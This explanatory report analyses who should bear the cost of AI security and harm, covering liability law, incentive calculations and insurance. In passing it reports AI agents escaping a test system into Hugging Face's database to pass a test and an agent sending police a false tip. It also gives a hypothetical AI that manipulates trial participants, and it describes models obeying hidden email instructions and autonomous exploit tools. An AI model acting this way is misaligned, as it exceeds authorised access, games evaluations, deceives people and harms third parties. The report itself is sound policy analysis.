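# Who should pay for AI security: developers, customers, insurers or governments

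## What AI security costs and how payment shapes spending

AI security means protecting AI systems from theft and misuse, and protecting everyone else from accidents that AI systems cause and attacks that they carry out or make cheaper. The costs include engineers' salaries, outside testers and the clean-up after a break-in. The usual candidates for paying are developers, who train AI models and sell access to them; customers, also called deployers, who use those models in their own businesses; insurers, who cover other people's losses for a premium; and governments, which can pay out of taxes. The choice among them is partly a matter of fairness, but it also has practical effects, because a company that expects to pay for a disaster has more reason to prevent it than one that expects somebody else to pay.

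Executives disagreed about who should pay for AI security at Reuters NEXT, a Reuters conference held in New York in early December 2026. CFi.CN's *AI网络攻击激增 企业高管质疑科技巨头责任归属* (2026) reports that the chief executive of Kraft Heinz argued that technology firms could not rely on self-regulation alone and that the creators of powerful models should take more responsibility, but was unsure who should pay for an attack. The head of UPS put more weight on a firm's own duty to protect the data it collects. UPS holds 70 petabytes of data and is responsible for it if something goes wrong. She still wanted AI laboratories to share responsibility for the cost of security, with the details depending on the case. According to InternetUA's *Компанії сперечаються, хто має платити за збитки від AI-атак* (2026), a Google representative compared the question to whether computer makers should be held responsible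 for crimes that people commit with their machines.

CFi.CN's *AI黑客攻击成本仅50美元 企业损失到底谁来赔* (2026) describes a hacker who spent about $5,000 on AI credits and broke into more than 100 company websites, or about $50 a site. Investigation, recovery and lost business often cost victims far more than that.

Google's comparison of AI developers to computer makers fits open-weight models better than models sold as a service. A computer maker cannot see how a machine is used after it is sold, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own servers receives every request and can refuse one or close the account. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so after release its developer is in roughly the same position as a computer maker.

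Under current law, a hacked firm mostly bears the loss itself. The main US computer crime statute punishes unauthorised access but, as InternetUA explains, allows no civil claim for negligent design of software or hardware. A victim that sues a developer for negligence has to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to meet that duty and so caused the loss. New EU product liability rules cover AI, but they mainly protect individuals and do little for a business that has lost data or trade.

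### Three things to protect

The executives were also talking about different things. "AI security" covers at least three jobs, and the benefits of each go to different people.

One job is securing the AI system itself. A developer has to guard the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A customer has to stop outsiders from hijacking the copy it has connected to its email or payment system. Both could lose a lot of their own money, so they would spend something on security even if nobody made them. They may still spend too little, since a thief can also use a stolen model to harm other people.

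One cost of AI security is keeping the system from harming outsiders. This means testing a model before release, making it refuse dangerous requests, and monitoring agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Much of the benefit goes to people who have no contract with the developer or the customer.

AI security also includes defending everyone else against attacks that AI has made cheaper. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, describes a tool called exploit_agent, which Google's researchers found on an exposed server. The tool reads published software updates, works out which weakness each one repairs, and writes an attack on computers whose owners have not yet installed the update. It can then try the attack without a hacker directing each step. UPS's chief executive said at Reuters NEXT that seven days might once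 have been an acceptable time to fix a flaw, but no longer is.

Google's chief threat analyst told Matthews that attackers are mostly still exploiting known flaws that nobody has fixed, only much faster and at greater scale. In *Thought for the week*, the lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh makes a similar observation about the wave of attacks in October 2026. He quotes a Wall Street Journal article that blames old software and forgotten systems in corporate networks, as well as software makers that go on selling "buggy new products". Ordinary software makers, which are neither AI developers nor customers in the sense used here, are therefore another party to consider.

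The victims vary widely. *AI Sharpens Cat-and-Mouse Hacking Battle as Companies Strengthen Defenses* (Sterling, Rhodes and Ersen, 2026) mentions supermarket fridges, a record cryptocurrency theft and an emergency over flaws in widely used web software. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 100 other organisations signed a letter asking industry and governments for a "global surge in cyber defense". They named hospitals and water treatment plants among the places at risk. *Google, OpenAI and Over 100 Companies Call for More Action* (Gil, 2026) notes that the main remedy they propose is more AI.

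A hospital or a food company can be attacked by hackers using an AI model without ever having bought one. If customers had to pay for protection against these attacks, the payer would be a bystander, unlike in the other two security jobs. One developer also can't protect everyone by refusing to help hackers. If a hacker can switch to another model that works nearly as well, the refusal costs the developer money and protects outsiders less than it seems to.

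### Prevention, checking and the losses that remain

Each of these jobs involves three kinds of cost. Prevention, which lawyers and economists call care, is the money and effort spent on making harm less likely or less severe. Verification is the cost of checking whether the prevention works, for instance by hiring people to attack a system and report how far they got. Residual loss is the harm that happens anyway.

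Different parties can pay these costs. A developer could pay for its own safeguards, its customers could pay for an independent audit of those safeguards, and an insurer could cover the break-ins that still happen. Three jobs with three kinds of cost make nine costs to assign, and someone can think developers should pay one of them without thinking they should pay all nine.

Verification is the easiest security expense to overlook because an audit does not stop an attack, but it lets others reward prevention. If customers and insurers cannot tell a well-defended model from a badly defended one, customers will not pay extra for the better model and insurers cannot offer a discount for it. Who pays the auditor also matters, because an auditor whom the developer picks and pays has a reason to keep the developer happy.

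Insurers already sell coverage for residual losses. They collected nearly $15 billion in cyber insurance premiums in 2025, and CFi.CN gives a forecast of $28 billion for 2030. These premiums cover computer incidents of all kinds, so they don't measure the cost of AI-related harm.

### A worked example

An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the party whose decision caused it. The $5,000 hacking spree illustrates this. If each of 100 victims spent $100,000 (an invented figure) on investigation and repairs, the total would be $10 million. That is two thousand times what the hacker paid for AI credits, and none of the $10 million would appear in the developer's accounts.

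A small calculation shows what this does to spending. The numbers are again invented, and all amounts are in millions of dollars. A firm spends c a year on prevention. The yearly chance of a serious harm is

0.10·e^(−c/10)

so a firm that spends nothing runs a 10% risk each year, and every further million removes roughly a tenth of whatever risk is left. The harm, if it happens, costs 1,000.

The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the damage: 1,000 × 0.10·e^(−c/10), or 100·e^(−c/10). Add the spending itself, and the total cost to society is

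T(c) = c + 100·e^(−c/10)

Spending more is worthwhile as long as one more million removes more than a million of expected loss. The best level is where the two are equal, which is where the slope of T is zero:

1 − 10·e^(−c/10) = 0

This gives e^(−c/10) = 1/10, so c = 10·ln 10 ≈ 23.0. (The slope rises with c, so this is a minimum.) At this level of spending, the chance of harm falls from 10% to 1% a year, the expected loss is 10, and the total cost is 33.0. Removing the last 1% is not worth the money, because another million of spending would reduce expected harm by less than a million.

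Now let the firm bear only 30% of the loss. The rest might fall on outsiders who cannot sue, or the firm might simply own too little to pay. The firm minimises its own costs, which are

c + 30·e^(−c/10)

The slope is zero where 1 − 3·e^(−c/10) = 0, so e^(−c/10) = 1/3 and c = 10·ln 3 ≈ 11.0, less than half the best amount. At that amount, the expected loss is 100/3 ≈ 33.3 and the total cost to society is 44.3.

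This is a sensible decision for the firm. It spends 11.0 and has an expected loss of 10, for a total cost of 21.0. If it had spent the full 23.0, its total cost would have been 26.0. Cutting back saves the firm about 5.0 but raises everyone else's expected loss by 16.3.

The same steps work for any share s of the loss above 10% that the firm bears. It spends 10·ln(10s) and leaves an expected loss of 10/s.

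| Share of the loss the firm bears | Firm's spending | Yearly chance of harm | Expected loss | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23.0 | 1.0% | 10.0 | 33.0 |
| 50% | 16.1 | 2.0% | 20.0 | 36.1 |
| 30% | 11.0 | 3.3% | 33.3 | 44.3 |
| 10% | 0 | 10.0% | 100.0 | 100.0 |

In this example, a firm that bears half the loss does almost as well for society as one that bears all of it, while a firm that bears a tenth spends nothing on security. Raising a firm's share from 10% to 50% saves 63.9, and raising it from 50% to 100% saves another 3.1. A different risk curve would give different figures, but the example suggests that partial responsibility can still be worth having.

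Much of the current political debate is about that left-hand column. Strict liability, a duty to pay for harm whether or not the payer was careless, is the most direct way to push the share towards 100%. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports growing support for it, along with worries that it might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might lead AI companies to move into their customers' lines of business. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, several US senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, arguing that it would give companies more incentive to combat attacks by rogue AI agents.

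### How much is enough? The Gordon-Loeb model

The standard version of this calculation is older than the present generation of AI. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, of the University of Maryland, published it in 2002 in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. In their model a firm holds some information. Without further spending, an attack on it succeeds with probability v, the vulnerability. The firm expects to lose L if the defences fail, where L already allows for the chance that an attack comes at all. Spending z lowers the probability of a breach from v to S(z, v), and the firm picks the z that makes its net benefit as large as possible:

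[v − S(z, v)]·L − z

Gordon and Loeb assumed that each further dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and that enough spending can bring the risk as close to zero as one likes. They studied two families of curves, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), in which α and β measure how well the spending works. For both, they proved that the best investment never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of vL, the expected loss without protection. They also found that with the second family, the best investment rises with vulnerability up to a point and then falls, because a very weak system can cost more to protect than the protection is worth.

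The worked example belongs to that second family if v is 0.10 and L is 1,000. Its expected loss without protection is 100 and its best spending is 23.0, well under the ceiling. The 37% can be derived by replacing the 10 in e^(−c/10) with a number k, which is larger when protection is more expensive. The best spending is then k·ln(100/k). This amount is small when protection is cheap, and it falls to zero once k reaches 100, because protection is no longer worth buying. It peaks at k = 100/e ≈ 36.8, where the best spending is also 36.8, or about 37% of the expected loss.

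Gordon and Loeb left open whether their ceiling on security spending held for every curve that met their assumptions, and later work showed that it does not. In *On the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), Jan Willemson built a curve for which the best investment reaches 50% of the expected loss, and showed that slightly looser assumptions allow figures close to 100%. Kjell Hausken found other exceptions the same year, including S-shaped curves, on which spending achieves little at first and a lot later.

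The 1/e ceiling fails, for example, if spending c million reduces the chance of harm to 0.10·(1 − c/100)², so that 100 million removes the risk completely. The total cost in millions is c + 100·(1 − c/100)². Its slope is zero where 1 − c/100 = 1/2, so the best spending is 50 million, which is above the ceiling of about 37 million (1/e of the 100 million expected loss without any spending). The ceiling fails here because each further million removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the last one did. Yuliy Baryshnikov proved in 2012 that the ceiling holds as long as that percentage stays constant or shrinks.

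It is hard to say whether returns on AI security spending diminish. Half a system for guarding model weights may be nearly useless if a thief needs only one unguarded route, in which case most of the protection comes from the later spending. Nobody has measured how protection changes with spending well enough for a developer to cite 37% as proof that it has done its part.

A second reason for caution, more relevant to who pays, is that the ceiling is a percentage of only the loss that the firm itself counts. The firm that bears 30% of the harm counts an unprotected loss of 30 and spends 11.0, or 36.6% of it. That is close to the maximum under the Gordon-Loeb rule, but less than half of what would be best for everyone. Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues showed in a 2015 extension that counting other people's losses raises the best investment by at most 37% of those expected losses. In the example,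 other people's unprotected losses are 70, so the increase could be at most about 26, and it is actually 12.

### Moving the bill

If spending falls because a firm does not bear its losses, the obvious remedy is to move the losses, but it is harder to decide who should bear them. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should reduce the sum of accident costs and the costs of avoiding accidents. This favours putting the loss on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Suppose a customer can reduce risk as much as the developer for half the money by limiting what an AI agent may touch. The 10 in the formula becomes a 5. The customer's best spending is then 5·ln 20 ≈ 15.0, the expected loss is 5 and the total is 20.0, against 33.0 if the developer does the work. Putting the loss on the developer would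 therefore waste 13.0 a year unless the developer could pay or persuade the customer to act. In real cases both parties can usually do something useful, and the least-cost avoider does not appear to be the same party in all the incidents of 2026.

Insurance also changes who pays for losses, but it creates two difficulties. One is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will bear the loss. A firm with complete cover, at a premium that does not depend on its behaviour, bears none of the loss and spends nothing on prevention. If the insurer can verify what the firm spends and sets the premium equal to the expected loss, the firm again minimises the sum of prevention spending and expected loss, and spends 23.0.

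Adverse selection arises when the riskiest buyers are the most eager to insure and the insurer cannot tell them apart from the rest. If half of an insurer's customers are careful firms with an expected loss of 10 each, and half are careless firms with an expected loss of 33.3 each, the insurer must charge every firm about 21.7 to break even. The careful firms may well decide that this is too much for cover worth 10 and leave, and the insurer must then raise the premium to 33.3.

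The party that receives the bill may pass it on. A developer that faced the full $33.0 million and had ten million subscribers could recover it by charging each of them $3.30 more a year, provided they did not leave for a cheaper rival. Customers may therefore pay in the end whatever the law says, but the choice of payer still affects how much care developers take. A developer that bears every loss but spends only $11.0 million on security has costs of $44.3 million to recover, so a more careful competitor can undercut it. Passing on losses also makes models that are risky to outsiders more expensive, so people use them less.

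### Four answers

People who think developers should pay argue that only developers can change the model itself, and that they will spend too little on securing it while third parties bear the losses.

The argument for having customers pay is that they decide, often at little cost, what a model is connected to and what it may do there, and that they hold the data an attacker wants.

Insurers could turn a rare, enormous loss into a yearly premium. They could also charge careless firms more, if they can tell which firms are careless.

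Governments have a role in paying because some of the protection benefits everyone, including people who never bought an AI product, and because some losses could be too large for any company or insurer to cover.

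## The case for making AI developers pay

People who want developers to pay usually begin by arguing that a developer knows its model well and can change it. The developer has tested the model for months before release and, if it sells access over the internet, can see how people abuse it afterwards. It can also fix a flaw once for everybody. Suppose a model tends to obey malicious instructions hidden in emails, and 2,000 customers have connected it to their inboxes. Retraining the model might cost the developer $3 million, while workarounds at $10,000 per customer would cost $20 million in total (these figures are invented).

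The developer also decides when to release a model and earns money from the release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), accepts part of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that whether somebody can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, goes further, saying that AI labs "can slow down any time they want to" and that the government will not act as their "liability shield" (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*).

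Bessent's example was the Hugging Face incident, which he called the responsibility of OpenAI's management. To pass a test, OpenAI's agents broke out of the test system and into the database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer had connected the model to anything, and no criminal had directed it. Probably only the developer could have prevented the break-in by controlling the model.

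Most incidents involve more than one party. Trout (2025), *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports a growing consensus among scholars that developers are the "least-cost avoiders" of AI harm, meaning the parties who can prevent it at the lowest cost. The paper attaches many caveats to this claim and does not try to prove it.

### Why developers spend too little on their own

Developers already have a commercial reason to prevent some kinds of harm. Trout points out that safety and product quality overlap. For example, a chatbot that invents facts loses business, so its developer will work on the problem even without the threat of a lawsuit. This incentive is weaker for rare disasters, because a buyer will not notice that a developer has cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, and the developer could have spent the same money and time on a more capable model.

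The race for market share makes this worse. In 2024, OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion or more on research and development, about one and a half times its revenue. A start-up losing money at this rate has to keep growing or its investors may leave, so it tends to favor work that brings results within months over work that takes years.

Trout cites several signs of neglect, including reports that companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team on controlling superhuman AI. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. Fewer respondents chose "much more" when the question also gave examples of frequent, smaller harms such as biased decisions, and he takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. A change of wording is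 weak evidence for that, and the survey measures what researchers want rather than what companies spend. Trout works for an AI insurer and favours compulsory insurance, although his employer did not fund the research.

The worked example shows how much a race could matter. A firm that bears 30% of a loss of 1,000 (all amounts are in millions of dollars) spends 11.0 on care. Now suppose that every million it spends on care also loses it a million in profit to a rival, because careful testing delays its release. Care costs the firm twice as much as before, and it minimises

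2c + 30·e^(−c/10)

The slope is zero where e^(−c/10) = 2/3, so the firm spends 10·ln 1.5 ≈ 4.1, and the expected loss rises from 33.3 to 66.7. The best amount for society is still 23.0, because the rival gains the profit the firm gives up. Even a firm that bore the whole loss would spend only 16.1.

A law that applied to both firms would make each bear a larger share of the loss. It would also slow both down, so a careful firm would lose less business to its rival.

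Amodei argues that competition can also encourage responsible practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in it. A safety reputation that attracted staff or customers would help offset what a firm spends on safety. But this works only for practices that outsiders can see, and Amodei himself calls the race to the bottom "very real". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him about the commercial incentives but doubts that the industry should police itself, noting that Amodei's own company is winning the race.

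### Delay as a payment

A developer can also give up development time for safety. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said no security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

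The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, found that the delay to Anthropic's training run gives the rest of the world very little extra time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that dangerous capabilities arrive two to three days later, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's research continued during the delay.

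Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland's group estimates that this would do more than the six-week delay if Anthropic kept it up while AI was speeding up its own development. It would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to impose would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

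The six weeks are a cost to Anthropic, while the three days are one kind of benefit to everybody else. The delay may have another benefit that the forecast does not count, since better-guarded weights are harder to steal. Still, a delay can cost the company a lot without benefiting the public much, so a developer should not get credit for safety simply in proportion to the sales it gave up.

A company that waits also risks that its rivals will not. OpenAI paused its training after the Hugging Face break-in (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026), but nothing obliged its rivals to do the same. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions".

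### Strict liability and negligence

The law can supply the missing incentive through strict liability, under which a developer pays for accidents however much care it took, or negligence, under which it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. In the worked example, both rules can produce the same amount of care. If courts require 23.0 of care under negligence, a firm that spends 23.0 never pays for an accident, while a firm that spends less has to cover the losses and faces a total cost of at least 33.0, so the firm spends 23.0. It also spends 23.0 under strict liability, because that minimises its total cost.

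Negligence and strict liability differ in how much risky activity they allow. Economists of law separate care, such as how cautiously someone drives each mile, from activity, such as how many miles they drive. Suppose a developer could release another model that would earn 28 before the costs of care and accidents. Under negligence, it would spend 23 on care, leave outsiders with an expected loss of 10 and make a profit of 5. Under strict liability, it would also have to pay the 10, so it would expect to lose 5 and would cancel the release. If the model's total value to society is 28, cancelling is the right decision.

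| Rule | Firm's care | Expected loss left to others | Firm releases a model that earns more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | 100.0 | 0 |
| Negligence, courts require 11.0 | 11.0 | 33.3 | 11.0 |
| Negligence, courts require 23.0 | 23.0 | 10.0 | 23.0 |
| Strict liability | 23.0 | 0 | 33.0 |

Courts that apply negligence must also decide how much care is enough. If they use industry practice as the standard, and the industry usually spends 11.0, a firm can spend 11.0 and owe nothing. Under strict liability, a court must determine what caused the harm and how large it was, but not how the developer should have trained its model. This is a considerable advantage for a technology that changes every few months.

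Strict liability can prevent a release that would benefit society, a drawback the table leaves out. A model may be worth more to its users than they pay for it. If users of the model that earns 28 get another 10 of value beyond what they pay, the release is worth 38 to society against a cost of 33.0, but under strict liability the developer would not release it.

### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has made the fullest case for strict liability. His *Your AI Breaks It?* compares training frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The law treats those activities as abnormally dangerous and already applies strict liability to them.

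Weil objects to negligence mainly because courts ask narrow questions. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, Weil expects a court to ask whether a developer ran the standard tests, but not whether it should have released a poorly understood model at all. If a criminal gets around the safeguards and uses the model for a huge scam, the developer is probably not liable, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

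While California was considering SB 1047, an AI safety bill, Anthropic proposed that developers should share liability for a catastrophe if their safety plans fell short of best practice. Weil replied that AI safety is an unsolved problem, so best practice may not be good enough. Sometimes the responsible choice is to hold a model back until the methods improve, but a developer that owes nothing as long as it follows best practice has little reason to wait.

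Amodei still favours liability based on fault. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies should pay for harm "when they fail to exercise reasonable care". He adds that obeying AI legislation should not protect them from lawsuits, and that liability without regulation is not enough.

Some harms are too large for any lawsuit to compensate. Weil proposes that courts respond to near misses with punitive damages, which are added to compensation. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The harm is limited, but it shows that the model deceives people, and a similar model might have waited and done something far worse. Weil would make the company pay for that larger risk as well as for the injuries.

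Punitive damages for near misses work better when near misses are common. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion and a court can collect at most $20 billion from one company, roughly the most Trout thinks commercial insurers could cover. If there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, punitive damages of $2 billion per near miss add up to the full $2 trillion. If there are only 10, the damages for each would have to be $200 billion, ten times what the court can collect. Weil concedes that punitive damages would probably fail in the second case, and that courts do not yet have good methods for estimating the size of the risk.

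American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. A near miss that did $5 million of damage would therefore support about $45 million in punitive damages, far less than $2 billion. Weil's own post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* lists this limit and the need to prove negligence as the two main gaps in current law. He is highly confident in that description of the law but calls his proposed remedies "much more controversial".

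*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) also discusses changes that would need new legislation, including compulsory liability insurance and a safety fund that would receive part of the punitive damages. The fund matters because liability gives a developer little reason to pay for research that would mostly make its rivals' models safer.

### Google's search summaries

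In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for the summaries that its AI writes above search results. Google argued that users can check the answers for themselves and know not to trust AI blindly, but the court rejected both defences and treated the summaries as Google's own words (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks the court was right. He considers an AI that rewrites other people's material to be closer to a newspaper, which is liable for what it prints, than to a phone company, which isn't liable for what callers say.

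Tests found mistakes in about 10% of Google's AI search summaries. Schneier calculates that this amounts to 16,000 wrong summaries a second, but that figure is too high unless every Google search produces a summary. Some of the errors are serious. Google's AI falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, and he is suing. Schneier thinks that if liability forces Google to invest until such errors are extremely rare, users and the people they search for will be better off.

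Schneier argues that an AI agent acts for whoever deploys it, and that the deployer should answer for it as it would for an employee. This rule makes the developer pay in the case of Google's summaries, because Google both built and deployed them, but when a customer deploys the AI, the customer pays. Air Canada, Schneier's other example, had to honour a discount that its chatbot had wrongly promised. An airline that buys its chatbot from a developer can recover only as much as their contract allows.

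### What US law offers a hacked company

In autumn 2026, the Trump administration centred its AI safety policy on liability. Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law works better than new rules.

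On 9 October, the administration's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to repair any harm. According to Kahn, the task force was responding to an Anthropic agent that had tried to fill in State Department visa forms and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and to Anthropic's delay of months in telling the governments involved. Kahn considers the order the closest the administration had come to imposing a requirement on AI companies. But Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, notes that the task force did not say what would happen to companies that disobeyed.

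But existing law may not make developers liable. Legal experts told Eastland that few precedents establish who pays for the damage done by a rogue agent, or how careful its developer has to be. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own. Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

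A hacked company that sued an AI developer for negligence would struggle to prove duty, carelessness and causation. If a criminal used an AI model to shut down a food company's warehouses, for example, a court may find that the developer owed the company no duty of care because the two had never dealt with each other. The company would also have to name a reasonable precaution that the developer skipped and prove that it would have stopped the attack. That would be difficult because the company may not know which model the criminal used, and the relevant records are on the developer's servers. Many US states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as the company's lost sales.

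Congress has several proposals for filling these gaps. Stanciuc reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, which is still close to a negligence standard. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act comes closer to Weil's position because it would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. It would also help third parties, such as the food company, to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

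### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has gone further than the United States with its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Weak cybersecurity can count as a defect. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely.

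Under the directive, individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data. They cannot claim for property used exclusively for work or data used professionally. If a faulty AI agent wipes someone's home computer, that person may have a claim. The food company has no such claim for its spoiled stock, lost records or lost sales, and would have to rely on its contracts or on national negligence law. In 2025, the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove.

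### When a criminal uses the model

American law sometimes holds a party liable for making a crime easier, which partly answers the common objection that the criminal, not the AI developer, chose to do the harm. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a US appeals court held a Washington landlord liable after an intruder attacked a tenant in a hallway that the landlord had left unguarded. However, the landlord had a relationship with the tenant, and an AI developer usually has none with a hacker's victims. Under the firmer EU directive, the manufacturer of a defective product owes the victim full compensation even if a third party, such as a hacker, helped cause the damage.

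Congress has protected gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, and AI developers might ask for similar treatment. Weil replies that nobody can make a gun that works for defending a home but not for murder, whereas AI developers already build safeguards that block some harmful uses. This distinction is fair for plainly criminal requests but weaker in cybersecurity, where a defender looking for flaws in a company's software may ask a model the same questions as a thief.

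It can also be hard for victims to prove that a developer caused their losses. Suppose three developers sell models that are equally useful to hackers. If a victim sues the developer whose model was used, it can truthfully say that the hacker would otherwise have used one of the others. All three can make this argument, so none of them pays, even though together they could have stopped the attack. Making each developer liable for attacks carried out with its own model would solve this problem, at least until hackers can get an equally good model for free.

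### Small developers and free models

Strict liability may drive small developers out of business, but it does not have to burden them as heavily as large ones. Suppose a small developer's model could do only a tenth of the harm in the worked example, 100 million instead of 1,000 million. Spending a million on care would then save less than a million in expected losses, so the best amount of care is zero and the firm's expected liability is 10 million. A regulation that made every developer spend 23.0 million would cost it more than twice as much. A year in which it actually owes 100 million could ruin the firm, which is a reason for it to buy insurance.

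If a small company can't afford adequate care for a model that could do as much harm as a large company's, its low prices are possible partly because strangers bear the risk. It is reasonable for liability to push such a company out of the market, although the public would lose some competition. Weil also warns that developers might move to countries with weaker rules. They would remain liable for harm they caused abroad, but a court judgment is hard to enforce against a company with no substantial assets in the victim's country.

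Open-weight models are the hardest case for strict liability because a developer that gives its model away can't charge users more to cover the harm. Imagine a free model that is worth 50 to its users and costs 33 in precautions and expected harm. Society gains 17 from it, but under strict liability the developer would have to cover the 33 itself, so it would probably not release the model. Large companies that publish open-weight models can pay from their other businesses, but they too would become more reluctant to release them.

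The EU directive handles part of this problem by exempting free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into its own product is still liable for the product's defects, so a company with revenue pays. But if a criminal downloads a model and runs it at home, the developer is exempt and no other company is involved, the victim can sue only the criminal. OpenAI's Sam Altman expects powerful open-source models to bring a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems", Kahn reports.

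## The case for making customers pay

A company that buys an AI agent to handle its invoices can let the agent draft payments for an employee to approve, or give it access to the company's bank account. The developer usually has no say in this decision and may never hear about it. People who want customers to pay point to choices like these, which often cost little to get right. In the worked example, the total cost to society fell from 33.0 million to 20.0 million when the customer could reduce risk at half the developer's cost.

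Customers also know how much a failure would harm them. One firm might use a model to write birthday greetings while another uses the same model to check medication orders, and the second firm should spend far more on supervision. A developer that paid for both would have to guess how much harm a failure could do to each firm. Farrer & Co's *Liability for AI in the supply chain* similarly says that the provider of an off-the-shelf system is unlikely to know what the buyer plans to do with it.

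English law leans the same way. In 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led legal group, published a statement on liability for AI harms. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, the taskforce found that a business cannot escape responsibility for false information just because a chatbot produced it, while developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they could not foresee. The taskforce's reason, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, is that people can use such a model for so many things that a victim may struggle to show that any particular use was foreseeable. A developer may therefore face less liability the more general its model is, which is an awkward result.

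In theory, making customers pay would make developers careful too. Suppose a developer's customers bear the whole expected loss of 100 million a year and can see how safe its model is. If the developer spends 23 million on care, the customers' expected loss falls to 10 million, so they would pay up to 90 million more for the model. The developer would then choose the best amount of care without any threat of a lawsuit. But this works only if customers can tell a safe model from an unsafe one and the losses fall on them, not on outsiders.

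### Shared responsibility

Cloud computing companies faced a similar problem when businesses began to store data on rented servers. Many early customers assumed that Amazon Web Services (AWS) would protect whatever they put there. *Beyond shared responsibility* (Dave Vellante and Krista Case, SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes how Amazon taught them that they had to protect some of it themselves. Under its "shared responsibility" model, the provider secures the cloud itself and the customer secures what it puts inside. For example, Amazon guards the buildings and the hardware, while the customer decides who can open its files. In 2019, a hacker got through a badly configured firewall at the bank Capital One and copied data on more than 100 million people from AWS servers. A US regulator fined the bank $80 million but did not fine Amazon.

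AI developers now divide responsibility in a similar way. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers decide what access and instructions to give its agents and are responsible for what the agents do. They must also set limits and review the agents' actions. Google extended its use restrictions to customers' AI agents in October 2026, according to *Google Cloud Terms* from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' contracts.

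This division suits agents less well than rented servers, because an agent chooses many of its own steps. Suppose the model that obeys instructions hidden in emails forwards a customer's client list to a criminal. The customer gave it permission to send files, but the developer trained it, and either could have prevented the leak. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents did something nobody had authorised, so a list of who secures which layer would not have helped much.

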